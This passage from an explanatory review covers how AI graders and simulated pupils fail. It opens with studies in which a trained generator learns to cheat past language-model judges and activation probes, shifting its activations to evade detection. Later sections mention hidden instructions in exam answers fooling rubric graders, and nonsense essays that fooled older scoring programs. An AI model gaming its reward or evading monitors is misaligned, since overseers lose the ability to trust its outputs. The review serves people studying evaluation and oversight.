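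A judge's accuracy before the generator was trained was a poor guide to how well it would work afterward. Four language-model judges did about equally well beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once training began. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43 points of accuracy, and three other judges that played no part in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses. Keeping a judge in reserve is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because the generator can learn to fool it without training against it.

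Weak penalties didn't stop the cheating, while strong ones reduced it but gave the generator more reason to evade the monitor. With the strongest penalties, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. For probes, dropping flagged responses from training worked better than penalising them. The generator then stopped shifting its activations to avoid detection, though it could still use forms of cheating that the probe had never recognised. Dropping responses made no difference with judges.

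Easier problems also helped, probably because honest work earned rewards more often. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on the easiest set. Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors, and either used a more capable judge or dropped responses that a probe flagged. On the medical questions, both kinds of monitor reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On the biographies, the improved judge reduced it by 86 points and the improved probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the generator learned to cheat.

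## Simulated pupils and machine-marked essays

Language models can also play pupils. Trainee teachers practise on them, and developers train AI tutors on conversations with them. A generator playing an eight-year-old has to perform far below its own ability. A correct answer is a mistake if that pupil could not have given it, and the grader has to detect such answers.

Raphael, a simulated third-grader, doesn't understand borrowing. In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if 30 were taken from 325, the model playing Raphael answered 295. That is correct, but Raphael's method gives 315. A grader with an answer key would accept 295 and reject 315, even though 315 is the answer Raphael should give. He should still get 325 − 14 right, because no column needs borrowing. A short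 program could mark his sums by applying his method, but it couldn't judge whether he would understand a hint.

### Competence leakage

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied Raphael and two other simulated pupils from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Each has a written profile of what the pupil does and doesn't know. Raphael knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart. If a teacher explains borrowing, he follows the steps but returns to his own method on the next problem. Cecilia, in first grade, adds 6 and 2 by drawing circles and counting on from 6, and doesn't know that 2 + 6 gives the same total. Caleb, in fifth grade, identifies a mystery powder by testing all five of its properties, and doesn't see that fewer tests might be enough.

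The study covers 130 conversations between these pupils and human teachers, with 3,339 pupil utterances. Human annotators had marked 488 of these as violations of the profile. Xu and colleagues searched the violations for two kinds of *competence leakage*. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses knowledge or a method that the profile rules out, as Raphael did with the apples. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices a mistake or learns something, contrary to the profile. Raphael did this when he explained that he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time.

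| Scenario | Utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage (% of violations) | Metacognition leakage (% of violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (Cecilia) | 958 | 181 | 36.5 | 7.7 |
| Subtraction (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9 | 12.4 |
| Mystery substance (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4 | 10.7 |

These figures don't show how often simulated pupils break their profiles, because the researchers chose conversations with at least one violation. Leakage was the main problem in subtraction and science. In the adding scenario it made up at most 44% of violations, so most were of other kinds, such as failing at something the pupil can do according to the profile.

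The researchers then took leaks by GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had played Raphael and Caleb, and tested whether the same teacher's question would cause another leak. They asked each question three times in each of four ways. In the first three, the model saw the question alone, with the earlier conversation pasted into its instructions, or with that conversation replayed turn by turn. In the fourth, the model gave its own replies from the start, and GPT-5 adjusted the teacher's lines to fit. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again.

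| What came before the question | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation replayed | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The single question also gave the lowest leakage rates for most of the other models, so a developer who tests a simulated pupil only with isolated questions will probably underestimate leakage. Xu and colleagues suggest that conversation creates a conflict between keeping the misconception and responding helpfully to the teacher. The replayed conversations may also have contained earlier leaks for the model to build on, which would explain why the rate rose less when the model wrote its own replies. The percentages could come from as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, so the smaller differences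 may be due to chance.

### Who marked the simulated pupils

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did most of the marking. When these language models classified the original violations, at least three of the four agreed in 78% of cases. A human audit of 30 of those cases matched the models' classifications 93% of the time, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 79% to 98%.

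The judges did worse on the new responses. At least three agreed on 86% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. Humans reviewed about 200 of the responses on which the judges had agreed and reached the same verdict on only 81%. The verdicts that were wrong by human standards mostly stayed in the results.

With this error rate, the difference between 90.0% and 88.3% is too small to be meaningful. The rise from 61.7% is much larger, but the judges may account for some of it. They saw a conversation only when the model had seen one, so they had more evidence of violations in some tests than in others. They also saw that a human had judged the original response to be a violation, and why. They were instructed not to assume that the new response repeated the violation, but this information may still have influenced them. GPT-5.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested, so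 it marked some of its own responses.

### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying difficulty the *competence paradox*. Developers train a model to be capable and to correct itself, then ask it to reason like someone who knows much less. When the model plays a child who has never learned borrowing in subtraction, it can't forget how to borrow, so that knowledge keeps shaping its answers.

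One proposal is that developers specify what the pupil can use at each moment, including concepts, methods and resources, and what causes the pupil's mistakes. The model should then apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes should follow from this profile and stay consistent across equivalent problems and throughout a conversation. Elsewhere it should perform at the pupil's level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. For example, a simulated pupil called Raphael should get 52 − 17 and 63 − 28 wrong for the same reason, before and after a hint, and still know that 18 − 9 is 9.

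Yuan and colleagues also propose that developers label each simulator by how well they have specified the pupil. The scale runs from E0, where nothing is specified, to E4, where data from real learners determine both what the pupil knows and how that changes. At E3, an explicit set of misconceptions causes the pupil's errors. Raphael's profile resembles E3, but it is only an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. A stricter design would determine the pupil's answers outside the model. In arithmetic, for example, a program could calculate Raphael's answer and the model would only put it into words. Yuan and colleagues list such outside controllers among the possible remedies, but their paper is theoretical and tests none of them.

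### Are abler models better at playing pupils?

Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less. This may be partly because every case they chose was a question on which GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which makes any other model look better by comparison. More reasoning didn't help consistently. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in all three conversation tests.

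Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found the opposite pattern. They compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who had answered 750 reading questions about 156 texts. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old who might not always be right. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as a real one, and they compared the two sets of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

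The last column of the table shows the divergence after the researchers limited the model's memory. The model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from those facts alone. The researchers chose four because an adult can hold roughly that many items in mind at once.

| Who answered | Average score | Divergence from pupils | Divergence with limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
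| A second group of real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 | – |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.120 |

The real pupils in the main group averaged 68.7%. Every model scored far higher, and the more capable model in each family was further from the pupils' results. Even random guessing came closer to them, because its scores were spread out while the models' scores were nearly all perfect.

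The two studies measured different things. ETS's judges checked whether a single reply broke a detailed profile, and a more capable model is usually better at following detailed instructions. Balog and Bakken's instructions didn't specify what the pupil didn't know, so a more capable model got more questions right. Their measure also depends on the whole group's scores, so a model that followed Raphael's profile perfectly could still imitate a class poorly, because every pupil would answer as Raphael does.

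Limiting memory brought the models' scores much closer to the pupils', but the models did not find the same questions hard. With the limit, the correlation between question difficulty for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and for the pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between the two groups of pupils. Choosing the four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose, so the improvement came from having less information, regardless of which facts it kept. A child may misread a sentence or remember the wrong detail, but the model recorded its four facts accurately.

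### Pupils who are too easy to teach

A realistic pupil should also respond differently to good and bad teaching. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave a model a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, then one of three kinds of feedback. Suppose the pupil has worked out ½ + ¼ by adding the numerators and the denominators. Targeted feedback explains that the fractions need a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception, and generic feedback only says that the answer is wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the pupil then gives the right answer, the *selective flip score* is

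SFS = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A pupil who improved only after targeted feedback would score 1. On arithmetic problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B gave the right answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, for a score of about 0.02. All seven models tested scored close to zero, and those best at correcting themselves without guidance scored lowest. The models were given the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so this is another test in which the pupil's gaps were unspecified and greater ability made the imitation worse. Asking the model to explain the pupil's reasoning first didn't help. Several models explained the misconception convincingly but dropped it as soon as the teacher said anything.

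Training helped considerably. Do and colleagues first fine-tuned models on examples of the behaviour they wanted, which raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. They then used GRPO. A right answer earned +1 after targeted feedback and −0.5 after the other two kinds, and any other answer earned the same amount with the opposite sign. With equal numbers of each kind of feedback, the average reward is

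⅓ [(2F(targeted) − 1) + (½ − F(misaligned)) + (½ − F(generic))] = ⅔ · SFS

so training directly increases the selective flip score, usually beyond the level that fine-tuning reached. The reward depends only on the pupil's final answer, so no judge has to decide whether the pupil seems realistic. But it assumes that a pupil should always learn from a well-aimed hint and never correct a mistake when told to try again. Real children do neither so reliably, and the study doesn't compare the trained models with any.

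### Comparisons with real pupils

Researchers have often skipped that comparison. In *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025) cite a review of simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019, before language models became dominant in the field. Almost half of those studies reported no formal validation.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, had models predict what real pupils said next in online mathematics tutoring. When the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 with ordinary instructions made the same error 2.2% of the time. A much smaller Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations did so 6.6% of the time. Even when GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the conversation that revealed how the pupil behaved, its rate was only 18.7%. Prompted models also wrote too much and too neatly. Where a real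 pupil typed "yes", GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence with thanks.

The prompted models were slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at predicting whether a pupil would be right, mostly because they nearly always gave right answers and the pupils were usually right too. Accuracy again hid a failure on the less common cases, here the ones where the pupil was wrong. The fault in the fine-tuned models was that their replies sounded much the same for every pupil.

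*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. One person's records are too few to train a model, so *StudentSim* first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on many people's records and then adapted it to each person. The paper measures each simulator's *fidelity*, which is how well its moves, errors or answers match the person's, and its *responsiveness*, which is how often it gives the right response after guidance on a wrong one.

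| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The fidelity gain in chess is large. In one position, three players chose three different moves, and their simulators predicted all three. The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret because they compare the simulator's response with the correct one, not with what the person did after guidance. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, and the real players and students never saw it. A simulated pupil that accepted every correction would get a perfect score, even though Do and colleagues consider this behaviour unrealistic.

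### What a tutor learns from an unrealistic pupil

When developers train a tutor on simulated pupils, the tutor is the generator and the pupil is part of its grader. The simplest reward is whether the pupil answers correctly after the tutor responds. With a pupil like gpt-oss-120B in the arithmetic test, a tutor would receive an average reward of 0.96 for explaining the right misconception and 0.93 for saying only that the answer was wrong, so it would have almost no incentive to learn to diagnose mistakes.

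Rewarding a tutor model for its pupil's success also encourages it to give away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor with an added reward for good teaching, and could adjust the balance between the two rewards. The more weight they gave to solving the problem, the more the tutor revealed. But judging good teaching requires another grader, which the tutor may also learn to exploit.

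Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, warn that a tutor can learn shortcuts that work only on its simulated pupil. They also say that combining a simulated pupil with a model as judge is circular. If both respond better to long, polite explanations, for example, a tutor that gives them will do well with both whether or not it would help a child.

The clearest evidence of such shortcuts comes from outside education. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained to carry out tasks for a simulated user. Their scores stayed high with that user, but when GPT-4.1 played the user, their scores rose and then fell, as in Gao's over-optimisation curves. The fall occurred when the training user's replies varied little, and more varied replies reduced the problem.

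Testing a tutor on several simulated pupils is a sensible check. *PEARL* (2026) reports that its tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than the untrained model with each of three simulated pupils. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a trick that works on only one of them, but the tutor could still be exploiting a weakness that all three share, such as already knowing the answer.

Yang and colleagues trained two chess tutors, one with one of their simulators as the pupil and the other with GPT-5.4 as the pupil. For both, a chess engine measured how much the pupil's move improved after the tutor's advice. As a check, competitive players then rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

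| Tutor | Responses without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim as pupil | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

GPT-5.4 may have been a poor pupil because it can sometimes find a good move despite bad advice, which would reward the tutor for that advice. But the drop in accuracy amounts to about 3 of 74 ratings. The gains with StudentSim are more convincing, though they may not all come from the simulated pupil. Unlike the other tutor's reward, the StudentSim tutor's reward also included a score for teaching style and a penalty for misdescribing the board. These additions alone might account for much of the gain in accuracy and personalisation.

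The players rated the advice, but nobody measured whether it improved anyone's chess. Such measurements are rare. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured what people learned, and one tested whether they retained it or could apply it to something new. Some of the human studies show gains. In a five-month high school trial, students whose practice problems adapted to them did better on an exam taken without AI help than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

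*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compared a tutoring system's simulated results with a classroom pilot. The simulation predicted students' experience well when they asked a single question. But in the tutoring mode, its average score hid a problem that appeared only when students with less knowledge used the system. Simulated pupils who know too much are least useful for finding such problems.

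### Nonsense essays and the flags that followed

Essay grading has the more familiar problem of work that looks better than it is. Early essay-scoring programs measured features such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and combined them using weights fitted to human marks. They couldn't assess whether an essay made sense. In 2001, ETS researchers reported inviting experts to fool the organisation's program, e-rater. One earned a high mark by repeating the same few paragraphs dozens of times.

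In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and students there and at Harvard built BABEL (the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator), a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. A commercial scoring program gave 5.4 out of 6 to an essay BABEL generated from the keyword "privacy". Other BABEL essays earned high marks from the scoring program e-rater on a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Perelman knew which features the programs rewarded and could deliberately produce them, whereas training leads a generator to such features through trial and error.

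Scoring programs now use *flags*, rules that withhold an essay's score or send the essay to a person when there are signs that the score can't be trusted. For example, the essay may be unusually short or long, repeat itself, copy the question or be off topic. Unlike a confidence threshold, a flag can catch an essay that the program scores with high confidence. ETS researchers published a flag for BABEL essays in 2018. But developers usually add a flag only after somebody has found the trick it is meant to catch, and a rule that detects BABEL's style may miss nonsense from a different generator.

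On the real GRE, a person also marked each essay, and a second person marked it if the first disagreed too much with the program. Nonsense that fooled only the program would therefore have gone to a second person. This protection works only if the first person does not also overrate essays with long words.

### Language models as examiners

A current language model would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense, but there are other ways to fool it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on marking law exams, cites a study in which attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against graders that used a rubric.

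Law exams are hard even for people to mark. When 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 German practice exams on an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average. One reason is that a legal problem can have several defensible solutions, so no answer key lists every acceptable one.

Marking criteria written for the particular exam help language models most. In one study, giving GPT-5 a model solution and a marking scheme for German law exams raised its agreement with human markers from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the public-law result comes from only 16 answers, and the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. On 205 answers from four American law-school exams, GPT-5's marks with the professor's rubric correlated with the professor's own at 0.78 to 0.93.

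High agreement doesn't guarantee fair marks. As Nagl points out, a grader that gave everyone three points too many could still correlate perfectly with the examiner, yet pass students who should fail. In the Polish appeal-chamber exam, the automated judge gave the three failing judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them 8 to 37, because each contained an error serious enough to fail it.

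Language models can also penalise good answers that the examiner didn't foresee. Suppose the answer to question A determines whether question B arises, and A is worth 4 points and B is worth 6. A student who defensibly concludes that B doesn't arise may get only 4 points out of 10. Marking that student out of 4 instead would allow a short answer to get full marks. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible solution as wrong, or to penalise the same error twice when later steps depend on it. Nagl found no study that had tested whether an automatic grader of law exams follows either rule.

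### Safeguards for real exams

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for an exam grader:

1. The examiner writes or approves a detailed rubric that gives credit for reasoning and for alternative solutions, and a program adds up the points.
2. The grader quotes the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks that the passage is in the answer.
3. Before real use, the grader marks test answers with known results, including empty answers, off-topic ones, copies of the question and answers with hidden instructions.
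4. The grader marks a sample several times, to show how much its marks vary.
5. People mark a sample independently, so that the examiner can compare the grader's agreement with theirs to their agreement with each other.
6. The grader proposes marks, but the examiner reads every answer and decides.
7. The system records the rubric, model version, evidence and any changes the examiner makes.

The second safeguard catches invented evidence, but a genuine quotation can still mislead, as when a student states a rule only to reject it. The third safeguard covers tricks like BABEL's, but passing it shows only that known tricks fail.

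The sixth extends the older essay flags. Nagl would flag answers that approach the question in an unexpected way, contradict themselves or fall near the pass mark, regardless of the grader's confidence. German law already requires the examiner to assess each answer personally. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and, from 2 December 2027, will require human oversight of them.

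Human review may be a weak check, because markers tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Nagl therefore recommends that examiners form their own view before looking at the machine's mark. Nobody has yet tested whether examiners catch a wrong mark that the machine proposes with high confidence. Review also limits how much work a machine can save. In one calculus exam, about 70% of the items had to go to human markers for the marking to match human accuracy.
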